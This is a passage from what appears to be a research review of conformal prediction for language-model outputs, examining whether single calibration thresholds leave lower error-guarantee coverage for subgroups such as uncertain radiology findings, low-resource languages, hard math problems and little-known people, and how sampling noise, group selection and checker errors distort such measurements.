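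The gap between categories is much larger than that. With the limit at 15%, the single threshold accepted 99.8% of Llama's entries, so users would again get roughly the unfiltered error rates. These were between 9% and 14% for body parts, findings definitely present and findings definitely absent, but 56% for uncertain findings, which radiologists express with phrases such as "cannot exclude". A limit of 25% likewise let through nearly all of GPT-4.1's entries. About 17% of its entries were wrong in each of the other three categories, compared with 70% of its uncertain findings.

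Only 88 of the 2,763 findings that the physicians marked were uncertain, so these rates are less precise than the others. Exact matching counts every disagreement as an error, so some of the errors may come from physicians and models drawing the line between "uncertain" and "present" differently. Still, changing "cannot exclude pneumonia" to "pneumonia" changes the meaning of a report.

With separate thresholds and a 10% limit, the procedure rejected every uncertain finding from both models. It accepted almost all of Llama's definite findings and definite absences, but rejected 52% of GPT-4.1's definite findings and 63% of its definite absences. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be quite wrong for another model in the same field, even when the two are about equally accurate overall.

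Shrestha and Kim stress that GPT-4.1 was mostly underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on X-ray reports. They suggest that the labels' standard format makes extraction easy, while radiologists write in shorthand. The tests also used different standards of correctness, with an AI checker for the labels and exact matching for the reports, so the scoring may explain some of the difference.

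If a hospital pooled these two sets of GPT-4.1 entries, the overall error rate would be just under 3%, because nearly 40 times as many entries come from the labels. A single threshold calibrated to a 5% error limit would therefore accept every entry, including the X-ray entries, a fifth of which are wrong.

### Legal questions

How far coverage falls on legal questions is still unknown. MMLU includes professional law, but Kumar and colleagues didn't use it. The closest of their 16 subjects are business ethics and professional accounting. Cherian and colleagues tested biographies and medical answers, Feng and colleagues tested medical and Wikipedia-based questions, and Shrestha and Kim tested medical documents. Kumar and colleagues and Noh and colleagues both name law as a field where reliable error rates matter, which is a reason to test coverage on legal questions.

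The medical results don't easily transfer to law. Legal questions would fall short of the target if they needed a stricter filter, or a more lenient answer set, than the other questions that share their threshold. A result for MMLU's professional-law subject wouldn't show whether this happens if the subject had its own calibration set, as the other MMLU subjects did, because it would then meet the target by construction.

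Agreement between samples may be a poor score for legal claims. The correct rule often depends on the place and the date, and a model asked about a smaller jurisdiction could output the rule of a larger one in every sample. The samples would then agree on a false claim, and the filter would probably keep it.

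## Is coverage lower in low-resource languages?

The most direct test suggests that coverage is a few percentage points lower in low-resource languages. It applied one threshold, with a 90% coverage target, to 51 languages, and coverage was 93% in English, 86% in Javanese and 84% in Khmer. But the test used short commands and a fixed list of answers, and in other experiments some of the lowest coverage was in Russian and even English.

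A low-resource language has little text and few labelled examples for a model to learn from. There is no agreed cut-off, but researchers often use a 2020 taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues, which runs from class 0 (least data) to class 5 (most). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, but warns that the taxonomy may underestimate the data available now. Some researchers call Basque low-resource even though it is in class 4.

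As with medical fields, a direct test needs to use one threshold for all languages and report coverage for each. Ideally, the prompts would be translations of one another, so that no language has lower coverage just because its questions are harder. With 51 languages and the same number of prompts in each, average coverage could be 90% even if the method failed on every prompt in five languages.

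No published study appears to have tested this on free-form answers. The nearest evidence comes from tasks in which a model picks from a fixed list.

### One threshold for 51 languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model that returns a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. The test used 150 voice-assistant requests from the MASSIVE dataset, which has translations of each request in many languages. For each request, the model chose among 59 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music.

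Each of 200 trials split the requests in half and calibrated one threshold on 75 requests in all 51 languages. The answer set contained every intent whose probability met the threshold. The trials were then repeated with a separate threshold for each language.

| Language | Top answer correct | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, own threshold | Sets with one intent, single threshold | Sets with one intent, own threshold |
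|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 93% | 91% | 53% | 56% |
| Welsh | 70% | 89% | 93% | 33% | 18% |
| Amharic | 69% | 89% | 93% | 35% | 20% |
| Albanian | 69% | 89% | 93% | 33% | 19% |
| Swahili | 68% | 87% | 95% | 27% | 7% |
| Javanese | 64% | 86% | 96% | 22% | 5% |
| Khmer | 65% | 84% | 94% | 30% | 8% |

Coverage under the single threshold averaged 91%, and it was below 90% in 16 of the 51 languages. That count proves little by itself. With 150 requests per language, chance would put about a third of the languages below 90% even if their true coverage were the same. The lowest of the 51 would come out at about 86%, not far above Khmer's 84%. (This assumes independent errors. The requests are translations of one another, so chance differences between languages should be somewhat smaller.)

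Besides English, the table lists the six languages in which the model was least often at least 90% confident in its top answer. All six missed the coverage target. They would usually be considered low-resource, and all are among the seven languages with the lowest accuracy. In a separate sample of 1,000 requests, the model was again much less confident in Swahili and Javanese than in English.

However, low-resource languages do not always fall short. Thirty of the 51 languages are low-resource (classes 1 to 3), so at least 14 of those met the target.

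Separate thresholds brought every language to at least 91% coverage, but made the sets much larger in some languages. Only 5% of the Javanese sets contained a single intent, and in the worst-affected language the average set listed 21.5 intents, compared with 3.0 in English. Rounding explains part of this. The model gives probabilities to two decimal places, and in one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds included every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. Separate thresholds also widened the gap between English and the lowest language in the share of single-intent sets from 30 to 51 points. With a different score, which adds up the probabilities of the higher-ranked intents, the gap grew only from 30 to 35 points.

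Coverage looks more even across languages on medical exams, probably because of the study's design. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target for two models in both languages. It treats each language as a separate setting, and if each also had its own threshold, coverage would match the target by the ranking argument. Arabic also isn't a low-resource language. With a 90% target, Qwen needed 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, though the two exams contain different questions. Coverage varied far more between medical subjects than between languages, with lows of 81% for microbiology in English and 78% for surgery in Arabic.

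### News and tweets in African languages

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, found larger shortfalls with a much simpler model. They did not use a language model but a classifier based on the frequencies of words and character fragments, which sorted news articles into seven topics. The articles were in 16 languages spoken in Africa, including English. They calibrated one threshold at a 90% target and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

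Average coverage was 90.2%, but it was 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili. Nigerian Pidgin, isiXhosa and chiShona, which also have little data, were well above the target at 94% to 96%. Using a separate threshold for each language brought coverage to between 89% and 91% in every language. The system labels an article automatically only if its prediction set contains exactly one topic and passes the rest to a person. With separate thresholds, the share of Somali articles it passed on rose from 9.5% to 42.9%.

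Vangala and Vangala's data don't fit well with their statement that the pooled threshold falls short in the "lowest-resource languages". Lingala had the smallest training set, with 608 articles, and its coverage was no more than two points below the target. Script doesn't explain the pattern either, since Amharic shares a script with Tigrinya, yet its coverage was also within two points of the target.

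Accuracy is a better explanation. When each language had its own threshold, more articles were passed to a person in languages where the classifier was less accurate (rank correlation −0.70). Accuracy can be low because the model has seen too little of a language or because the articles are hard to sort. The articles are not translations of one another, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

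They also classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Coverage fell more than two points short of the target in seven of the 12 languages used in training. It was 77.5% in Oromo and 81.2% in Tigrinya, which were in neither the training data nor the pooled calibration set. Leaving those two languages out of calibration violates exchangeability, so their results are not evidence that average coverage can hide a gap.

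A difference between the calibration and test samples can also look like a language gap. When Vangala and Vangala calibrated on the official development tweets and tested on the official test tweets, coverage in Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%, even though the language had its own threshold. When they split the same tweets at random, coverage returned to 90%. The language was the same both times, so the cause must be a difference between the official development and test tweets.

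### Translation quality in 16 language pairs

In translation, coverage depended more on the direction of translation than on the amount of data. *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zerva and Martins, 2023) studied COMET, a model that predicts the score a human judge would give a translation. Conformal prediction puts an interval around the predicted score, and coverage is the share of intervals that contain the human score.

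They calibrated one threshold on equal-sized samples from 16 language pairs, aiming for 90% coverage, and tried five ways of estimating COMET's uncertainty. Average coverage was close to the target for all five, but coverage in individual pairs ranged from 78.6% to 99.1%. The table shows two of the methods. Monte Carlo dropout runs COMET repeatedly with parts switched off at random, and direct prediction trains a second model to predict the size of COMET's errors.

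| Language pair | Coverage, Monte Carlo dropout | Coverage, direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| English to Tamil | 95.2% | 85.8% |
| Tamil to English | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| English to Russian | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| Russian to English | 82.8% | 88.8% |
| English to Chinese | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| Chinese to English | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| Pashto to English | 85.4% | 78.6% |

With Monte Carlo dropout, coverage was below 90% for all nine language pairs translating into English and above 90% for all seven translating out of it. A shortage of Tamil data can't explain why coverage was too low from Tamil into English and too high from English into Tamil. Coverage was better for Pashto, the clearest low-resource case, than for Russian and Chinese.

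With direct prediction, Pashto to English had the lowest coverage and English to Tamil also fell below the target, which gives some support to the idea that scarce data lowers coverage. But with a third method, Pashto to English reached 92%, and English to Russian and English to German were lowest, at 86%. The language pairs with low coverage can therefore change with the uncertainty score, even when the translations are the same.

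The human scores may explain part of the difference in coverage between translation directions. If judges were less consistent when scoring translations into English, more of their scores would fall outside the intervals, however well COMET handled the languages.

Calibrating each language pair separately brought coverage to between 87.7% and 91.7% for all five methods. The ranking argument applies here too, and Zerva and Martins could easily calibrate by pair because the language pair is always known.

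Coverage varied more with translation quality than with language. With Monte Carlo dropout, the intervals contained the human score for less than half of the worst translations (at least 1.5 standard units below the judge's average). Grouping by quality helped less than grouping by language, because the system has to rely on predicted quality until a human has judged the translation. Coverage could be lower for low-resource languages if translations involving them are worse on average, but the experiment doesn't test that.

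*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* comes closer to free-form text because it builds sets of possible next words as a model translates. Its method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current context, so the threshold changes from word to word. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports results for this method on German-to-English and Japanese-to-English translation. Coverage missed a 90% target by at most 8 points, which the thesis attributes to differences between the calibration and test data. German and Japanese are both well-resourced, so these results don't show whether coverage is lower in languages with little data.

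### Names in nine European languages

Coverage fell short even in English in a test on finding names in text. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*, Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik (2026) used a model that labels each word of a Wikipedia sentence as part of a person, place, organisation or other name, or as none of these. The answer set contains several possible labellings of the whole sentence, and it counts as correct only if one of them is right for every word.

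| Language | Coverage, single threshold | Labellings per set, single threshold | Labellings per set, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Dutch | 98.9% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| German | 98.5% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Italian | 96.8% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| French | 96.6% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Portuguese | 96.4% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Polish | 95.0% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| English | 93.8% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Russian | 92.3% | 1.9 | 6.7 |

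The target coverage was 95%. None of the nine languages is low-resource, and the language with the most data has the second-lowest coverage. Script might contribute to the result for Russian, but not for English.

Sentence length and the number of names in a sentence are other possible causes. Coverage fell from 98.4% for sentences of up to ten words to 93.3% for those of more than 40, and from 97.3% for sentences with one name to 90.2% for those with four. A language whose sentences are longer or contain more names would have lower coverage even if the model handled every language equally well. The labels may also vary in quality, because a program generated them from Wikipedia. With a separate threshold for each language, coverage was between 96% and 97% in all of them, so it rose in English and Russian and fell in languages such as Spanish and Dutch.

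### Would a claim filter show the same gap?

All of these experiments use answer sets or intervals. A claim filter could behave differently, because lower confidence in Javanese would make it delete more text without necessarily lowering its coverage.

Yao and colleagues' main experiment gives a rough idea of what might happen. Their system accepts the model's top answer if its probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise passes the request to a person. They call the share of accepted answers "coverage". The acceptance rule works like a filter that keeps or deletes a one-claim answer, except that the 0.9 threshold is fixed in advance and not set by conformal calibration.

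On 1,000 voice commands per language, gpt-6-luna's answer was accepted for 59% of the English commands and 27% of the Javanese ones. The error rate among accepted answers was 5.1% in English and 8.1% in Javanese. If a deleted answer counts as a success, as it does for a claim filter, the failure rate across all commands is 3.0% in English and 2.2% in Javanese. The filter's coverage would therefore be slightly higher in Javanese, although it would delete more of the answers.

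The share of accepted answers generally falls further below English in languages with less data. In the 150-request sample, it was 17 points lower than in English for class 1 languages, 22 for class 2, 12 for class 3, 7 for class 4 and 8 for class 5. Translating the requests into English removed most of the difference in confidence, which suggests that the language caused it, not the content of the requests.

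The filter would have had a real coverage gap on another task, XNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI has the same sentence pairs in 15 languages. These figures are for 300 pairs per language, and the last column is calculated from the number of wrong answers accepted.

| Language | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage if deleted answers count as successes |
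|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 11% | 92% |
| Spanish | 57% | 16% | 91% |
| Bulgarian | 61% | 15% | 91% |
| Urdu | 47% | 29% | 87% |
| Chinese | 60% | 24% | 86% |
| Swahili | 56% | 28% | 84% |
| Turkish | 58% | 27% | 84% |

Coverage averaged 88% over all 15 languages, so Swahili was about 3 points below the average and 8 below English. The amount of data explains only part of the variation. Bulgarian had coverage as high as Spanish, while Chinese, which has far more data than Bulgarian, had coverage almost as low as Swahili.

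Confidence tracked accuracy more closely on the voice commands than on the sentence pairs. On the voice commands, confidence fell sharply in the languages where the model made more mistakes, so the filter caught most of the extra errors. On the sentence pairs, accuracy was 15 points lower in Turkish than in English, but the share of answers the filter accepted was only 10 points lower, and more of the mistakes got through. For a chatbot's answers in Swahili or Khmer, coverage would depend on whether the claim scores also fall sharply where the chatbot makes more mistakes.

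## How large are the gaps, and how much of them is measurement error?

At a 90% target, the largest gap on real questions is 34 percentage points, for grade-school math problems. Chance explains only about 3 of those points, but much of the rest comes from how the researchers sorted the problems. For little-known people, the gap is 3 points at a 90% target and 6 points at 80%. The 6-point gap would disappear if the program that checked the biographies had wrongly failed about one in 13 of the correct ones in that group. The gap on TriviaQA's hardest questions, 15 points at an 80% target, is the best supported.

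The table lists each group's coverage, measured under a single threshold for all prompts. The last column is the group's error rate divided by the permitted rate, so 2.0 means twice as many errors as the guarantee allows.

| Study | Model | Group | Target level | Group coverage | Shortfall (points) | Error rate ÷ permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People with low page views | 80% | 74% | 6 | 1.3 |
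| Noh and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People with low page views | 90% | 87% | 3 | 1.3 |
| Noh and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People with low page views | 95% | 94% | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA, hardest 7.5% | 80% | 65.1% | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA, hardest 7.5% | 70% | 49.3% | 20.7 | 1.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K, worst fifth | 95% | 79.9% | 15.1 | 4.0 |
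| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K, worst fifth | 90% | 56.4% | 33.6 | 4.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K, worst fifth | 80% | 18.5% | 61.5 | 4.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | Flickr8k, worst fifth | 97% | 85.2% | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| Su and colleagues | Llama-2-13b | WebQuestions, worst set size | 65% | 46.7% | 18.3 | 1.5 |
| Su and colleagues | Llama-2-13b | TriviaQA, worst set size | 80% | 75.7% | 4.3 | 1.2 |
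| Yao and colleagues | gpt-6-luna | Voice commands in Khmer | 90% | 84% | 6 | 1.6 |
| Yao and colleagues | gpt-6-luna | Voice commands in Javanese | 90% | 86% | 4 | 1.4 |
| Vangala and Vangala | Word-frequency classifier | News in Somali | 90% | 77.5% | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Zerva and Martins | COMET | Pashto to English | 90% | 78.6% | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| Singer and colleagues | Name-tagging model | Russian sentences | 95% | 92.3% | 2.7 | 1.5 |

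The ratio is better for comparisons than the shortfall because it changes less with the target. On GSM8K, the shortfall ranges from 15 to 62 points, while the ratio stays between 4.0 and 4.4. When average coverage meets its target, the α/w limit caps the ratio at 1/w, which is 5 for a group with a fifth of the prompts and about 13 for a group with 7.5% of them. The Flickr8k ratio is somewhat misleading because average coverage there also missed the target. The worst group's error rate was 3.3 times the actual average.

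Some figures from the other experiments don't belong in the table:

- Cherian and colleagues show failure rates for their five page-view groups as box plots, without printed values.
- Liu and Wu report errors without a sign, with a mean of up to 0.1 across 77 groups and up to 8.0 points in the single groups they list.
- Shrestha and Kim's 25.7% for pediatric use is five times the permitted rate, but it is the share of extracted entries that were wrong, not the share of drug labels with a mistake.
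- Kumar and colleagues' 83% for business ethics comes from a threshold borrowed from another subject.
- Yao and colleagues' results on sentence pairs, such as 84% in Swahili, come from a fixed cut-off of 0.9 that nobody calibrated.
- The 57.4% in the simulation by Ye and colleagues describes invented data.

### Small groups are noisy

If a group has true coverage c and m test prompts, its measured coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/m). Biographies of the least-viewed people make up 1.5% of the 2,500 test biographies in Cherian and colleagues' data, or about 38. At 90% coverage, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/38), or about 5 percentage points, so a group of this size with true coverage of exactly 90% could easily have measured coverage of 80% or 100% in a single split.

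Averaging over 200 random splits has limited benefit because the splits reuse the same people. The collection has only about 128 little-known people, and each lands in the test set about 59 times. With 128 people, the standard error can't fall below about 2.7 points, however often the data are reshuffled. The spread of a box plot over 200 splits therefore isn't a margin of error for other little-known people.

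For a group chosen in advance, this noise is as likely to hide a gap as to exaggerate it. But it inflates a mean absolute error, because chance deviations in either direction count as positive errors.

The low-view group in the experiment by Noh and colleagues is much larger. If it holds about a third of all 8,516 people, the standard error is 0.8 points at the 80% target and 0.6 at 90%. The shortfalls at those targets are 6 and 3 points, well beyond sampling error. The 1-point shortfall at 95% is not clearly beyond it, especially since the published figures are rounded to whole percentages.

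Ye and colleagues don't state their group sizes, but every worst-group figure for GSM8K corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 660 (56.36% is 372/660). This would be consistent with five splits of 132 problems per group. Even with only 132 problems in total, a group with true coverage of 90% would almost never have measured coverage as low as 56%.

### The lowest of many groups will look bad by chance

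Suppose a study has 77 independent groups of 40 test prompts, and the true coverage is 90% in all of them. Each group should have four failures on average. The chance that a particular group has nine or more is only 1.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 77 does is 1 − 0.985⁷⁷, or about 70%. The group with the most failures has 9.1 on average, so the lowest observed coverage averages about 77%. A researcher who reported only that group would typically report a gap of about 13 points, all of it due to sampling error.

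| Independent groups of 40, all with 90% true coverage | Average of the lowest observed coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 77 | 77% |

Overlap between groups weakens this effect. "Women" and "North American women" share many of the same biographies, so their coverage tends to rise and fall together. Seventy-seven overlapping groups might behave like 20 independent ones, in which case the lowest coverage would average about 80%. The simplest way to get the exact figure is to simulate failures at the target rate on the real list of people and groups.

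Each of Liu and Wu's 77 groups has at least about 85 test biographies. If all the groups were that small and independent, measurement error alone would bring the lowest measured coverage down to about 82% on average. With larger, overlapping groups, the lowest would be higher.

Overlap between groups also weakens their finding that group information helped the regression method most for people with few Wikidata properties. For Llama 2, the five groups that gained most were everyone with fewer than 25 properties and four subsets of that group: those on IMDb, those not on IMDb, the men, and those without a listed sport. These are largely the same people, so the five results are closer to a single finding. Mistral's biographies showed the same pattern, which is better evidence, although the biographies described the same people as Llama 2's.

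Picking the lowest group always inflates the gap, but by very different amounts:

- On GSM8K, the lowest of five groups of 132 problems would average about 87% if all had 90% true coverage. Selection therefore explains about 3 of the 34 points.
- TriviaQA had only two groups, and the researchers labelled one of them as hard before measuring coverage, so selection explains almost nothing.
- Low page views were also an obvious place to expect a gap, and there were only three page-view groups.
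- Khmer had the lowest coverage of 51 languages, so most of its 6-point shortfall could be selection.
- The 78.6% for Pashto to English is the lowest of 80 figures, from 16 language pairs and five methods.

The results for one of Zerva and Martins's methods split cleanly between translation into English and out of it, and selection can't explain that split. If direction made no difference, chance would separate the nine pairs from the seven this cleanly once in 11,440 times.

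### An unlucky calibration set hits hard groups hardest

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the coverage that results from one particular calibration set "training-conditional".

For independent prompts without ties, its distribution follows from the ranking argument. Replace each prompt's required threshold by the share of all possible prompts that need a threshold no higher than it does. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Calibration picks the k-th smallest of n of them, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and the share it picks is the coverage the system will have from then on. The k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers has a known distribution:

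coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1)

With 99 calibration prompts and a 90% target, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About nine out of ten calibration sets give coverage between 85% and 94%. With the 5,890 biographies that Cherian and colleagues used for calibration, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points.

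That is the variation in average coverage. Coverage in a hard group can vary much more. If nearly all failures fall in a group with a share w of the prompts, a small change in the threshold barely affects anyone else, so

change in group coverage ≈ change in average coverage ÷ w

For a fifth of the prompts, the change is five times as large. Ye and colleagues' results on GSM8K show a ratio close to this. At the 90% target, the standard deviation between splits was 1.4 points for average coverage and 6.2 points for the worst group. Both figures include some noise from the choice of test problems. Two developers who followed the same procedure with different calibration problems could easily get 50% and 62% coverage in that group.

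A single calibration can therefore make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Averaging over many splits removes most of this error, so the error doesn't explain the large gaps in the table.

Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't remove the variation in coverage. Each split has about 88 calibration biographies of the least-viewed people. A threshold based on them alone would give 91% coverage on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so coverage of 87% in such a group after correction doesn't necessarily mean the correction failed.

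### Sorting prompts by the score

The GSM8K result has a more serious problem, which more data wouldn't fix. If we sort prompts by the threshold each one requires and divide them into five equal groups, a single threshold with a 90% target fails on the 10% of prompts with the highest requirements. Those prompts are all in the top group, so that group has 50% coverage and the other four have 100%. This would happen with any data, even if the prompts' requirements differed only by luck.

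The average loss that Ye and colleagues used for sorting can be very close to the required threshold, which is the lowest loss of a right answer. The two are almost equal when a problem has five right answers with similar losses.

The next table compares measured coverage with what sorting by the required threshold would have given, based on each test's actual average coverage.

| Data | Target level | Worst group if sorted by required threshold | Worst group as measured | Share of all failures in that group |
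|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90% | 52% | 56% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| Flickr8k | 97% | 78% | 85% | 67% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 0% | 65% | 13% |

The GSM8K figures are too close to the extreme case to show much about how coverage varies with difficulty in the ordinary sense. A developer who can compute the average loss can still predict where the failures will occur.

On TriviaQA, by contrast, the hard group contains 7.5% of the questions and 13% of the failures, which is far from the extreme. The simpler method that beat the single threshold on GSM8K is a useful comparison because it aims to return the same number of answers to every question, so high losses alone can't leave a hard question with an empty set.

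With a fixed number of answers and an 80% target, coverage on TriviaQA was 81.6% overall and 69.7% on hard questions, a gap of 12 points. With the single threshold, the gap was 15 points. At the 75% target, the gap was 17.5 points with the fixed number and 18.2 with the threshold. Most of the TriviaQA gap therefore remains without the threshold, because the model more often fails to give a right answer to hard questions. On GSM8K at the 90% target, the gap was 10 points with the fixed number and 34 with the threshold. On Flickr8k, it was 3 points with the fixed number and 10 with the threshold.

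The verifier's loss still helps decide which questions count as hard, so the control is imperfect. Even so, 10 points is a more believable estimate of the difference for hard math problems than 34 points, though it comes from a method with 96% average coverage.

Yao and colleagues' language results have a milder form of the problem. Their comparison with English covers the six languages in which the model was least confident. The answer sets use the same probabilities as that confidence measure, so these languages were likely to fall short of the coverage target.

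Sorting by a score can also hide a gap, as it did when Noh and colleagues grouped biographies by estimated risk.

### When the checker is wrong

Researchers rarely check thousands of claims by hand in these experiments. Cherian and colleagues used a language model to check claims against Wikipedia passages. A little-known person probably has a shorter page, so a true claim is more likely to be missing from it. If the checker marks that claim false and the filter keeps it, a correct biography counts as a failure, which inflates the measured gap.

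The effect depends on how much text the filter keeps and how many false claims the rule allows. Suppose a filtered biography has 15 claims, all true, and the checker wrongly rejects each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of rejecting a true claim | Counted as a failure, no false claims allowed | Counted as a failure, three allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 79% | 6% |

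Cherian and colleagues' rule allowing up to three false claims therefore protects their result from scattered mistakes by the checker. It protects less against clustered mistakes, which their procedure may produce. To keep its answers consistent, the checker sees its verdicts on earlier claims in the same biography, so one wrong verdict can lead to another.

Noh and colleagues' stricter rule has no such protection, but at the 80% target their filter kept only about 75 claims per 100 low-view biographies (if each started with about 25). Six wrong verdicts among those claims would be enough to explain the shortfall, because coverage would be 80% if six of the 26 failures were really correct. This calculation is rough because the threshold was set with the same labels, so correcting them would also move the threshold.

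An 8% checker error rate on obscure people wouldn't be surprising. But the errors would have to be concentrated in that group to explain the difference between groups, since similar errors everywhere would leave it in place. Closing the full 11-point difference from high-view people would take about 11 more wrong verdicts per 75 claims in the low-view group. Cherian and colleagues don't report how often their checker was wrong for either group.

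Checkers also accept false claims, for instance when a claim resembles a passage but gets a detail wrong. Such mistakes hide a gap if they are more common for little-known people. If u is the share of correct outputs that the checker fails, and v is the share of faulty outputs that it passes, then

true failure rate = (measured failure rate − u) / (1 − u − v)

If the measured failure rate is 26%, with u = 8% and v = 10%, the true rate is 0.18/0.82 = 22%. The shortfall at an 80% target would then be 2 points instead of 6. u and v have to be measured separately in each group, because an average over all biographies would hide how they differ between groups.

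Medical labels have a related weakness. For their health questions, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether a reference answer supported each claim, so a true claim that the reference answer left out counted as false. Physicians wrote the reference answers for 201 of the K-QA questions, and a language model wrote the rest. A difference in coverage between two sources of questions could therefore reflect how complete their reference answers are.

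Label errors are less of a concern for grade-school math, where each problem has one numerical answer. On TriviaQA, a checker that compares wording can reject a correct answer phrased differently from the reference, which would inflate the gap if it happened more often on hard questions. In the language tests, a bad translation can make the reference label wrong, and this may be more common in languages with few translators. These errors would make the model look worse in the languages where researchers expect a gap.

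### What a sound test would report

In a sound test, researchers would define the groups before looking at coverage, using information from outside the model, such as page views, language or a teacher's rating of difficulty. They can still search for unexpected groups with low coverage, but they should measure coverage in those groups again on new prompts, because the original figures contain selection error from the search.

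For each group, the report would give the number of different prompts in calibration and testing, the number that met the criterion, and how far the result was above or below the target. Suppose the target is 90%, and 30 of 38 biographies of the least-viewed people met the criterion. The report would list 79%, 11 points below the target, with a 95% interval from 64% to 89%. That interval just excludes 90%, which would be weak evidence of a gap if this were the only group, and almost none if it were the lowest of 77. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 77 groups at 5%, each interval has to extend about 3.4 standard errors on each side instead of 2. This rule also holds when groups overlap, though it is then stricter than necessary.

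The interval should be based on the number of different people or questions, not the number of random splits. Variation between calibration sets needs a separate figure, because a developer will calibrate only once.

People should check a random sample of outputs from every group without seeing the program's verdicts. The sample should include both outputs the program passed and outputs it failed, so that reviewers can find false claims it accepted and true claims it rejected. For little-known people, reviewers also need sources beyond the Wikipedia page the program used, because if they rely on the same short page, they will reject the same true claims.

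## What does the gap mean for systems in use?

A stated 90% success rate applies to prompts drawn at random from the calibration mix, but few people's questions follow that mix. For example, a patient with a rare disease may ask twenty questions in a month, nearly all about that disease.

In the invented example with 80% common and 20% rare topics, a single threshold gave 100% coverage on common topics and 50% on rare ones. If a share r of someone's questions are about rare topics, that person's coverage is

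(1 − r) × 100% + r × 50%

The share of answers with no false claim comes to 90% for a person whose questions match the calibration mix, 75% for someone who asks about rare topics half the time, and 50% for someone who asks only about rare topics. Out of twenty answers, a typical user should expect two with a false claim, while a patient who asks only about rare topics should expect about ten, even though both see the same "90%" label.

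### When the prompt mix changes

The same formula applies to a whole system. If rare topics grow from 20% to 50% of all prompts, overall coverage falls from 90% to 75%, even though coverage within each group stays the same. This could happen when a specialist clinic adopts a chatbot that its developer calibrated on general health questions. The clinic's prompts don't come from the same source as the calibration set, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

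The measured gaps give a rough idea of what real systems could lose. The last column assumes that coverage within each group stays the same.

| Data | Target level | Overall coverage, original mix | Overall coverage if the group grows to half of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, worst fifth | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| TriviaQA, hardest 7.5% | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| Biographies, low page views | 80% | 81% | 79% |

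The loss in overall coverage equals the change in the group's share multiplied by the difference in coverage between the group and the rest. For biographies, that difference is about 11 points, so even a large change in the group's share reduces overall coverage only a little.

Average coverage can't fall below worst-group coverage, however the groups are mixed. If every group has 90% coverage, the average is 90% in any mix. An operator who can't predict the prompts therefore learns more from worst-group coverage than from the average.

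Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested changing mixes of questions directly in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. Llama-3-8B answered questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers from each dataset and tested on 100 mixtures in other proportions. Their threshold was meant to catch a chosen share of the model's wrong answers, which is a different target from coverage. The ordinary method caught close to the target share on average, but the share varied more across mixtures than it did with a method that gave extra weight to calibration questions resembling the new one.

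Their image-recognition tests measured this variation. With 26 image categories and a 90% target, one model's coverage averaged 90.5% over 100 mixtures, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. When the proportions changed less, the standard deviation was 1.1 points. The average stays near the target because the mixtures vary around the balanced mix used for calibration, so gains and losses in coverage cancel out. An operator can't rely on this canceling because they have only one mix at a time.

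A harsher test is to calibrate on one subject and evaluate on another. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 MMLU subjects, using 16 open models and a 90% coverage target. Every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs were below 90%.

The second result is less alarming than it sounds. A threshold set on a hard subject gives too much coverage on an easy one, and the reverse swap gives too little, so about half of the pairs would be expected to fall short of the target coverage. But the study tests every pair, so it avoids the selection problem in Kumar and colleagues' cross-subject test.

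Lin and colleagues then gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject. Median coverage rose for every model, and the answer sets grew modestly. The method needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject, which an operator can take from its logs. However, the guaranteed coverage is reduced by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and measuring that difference requires labelled answers from the new subject.

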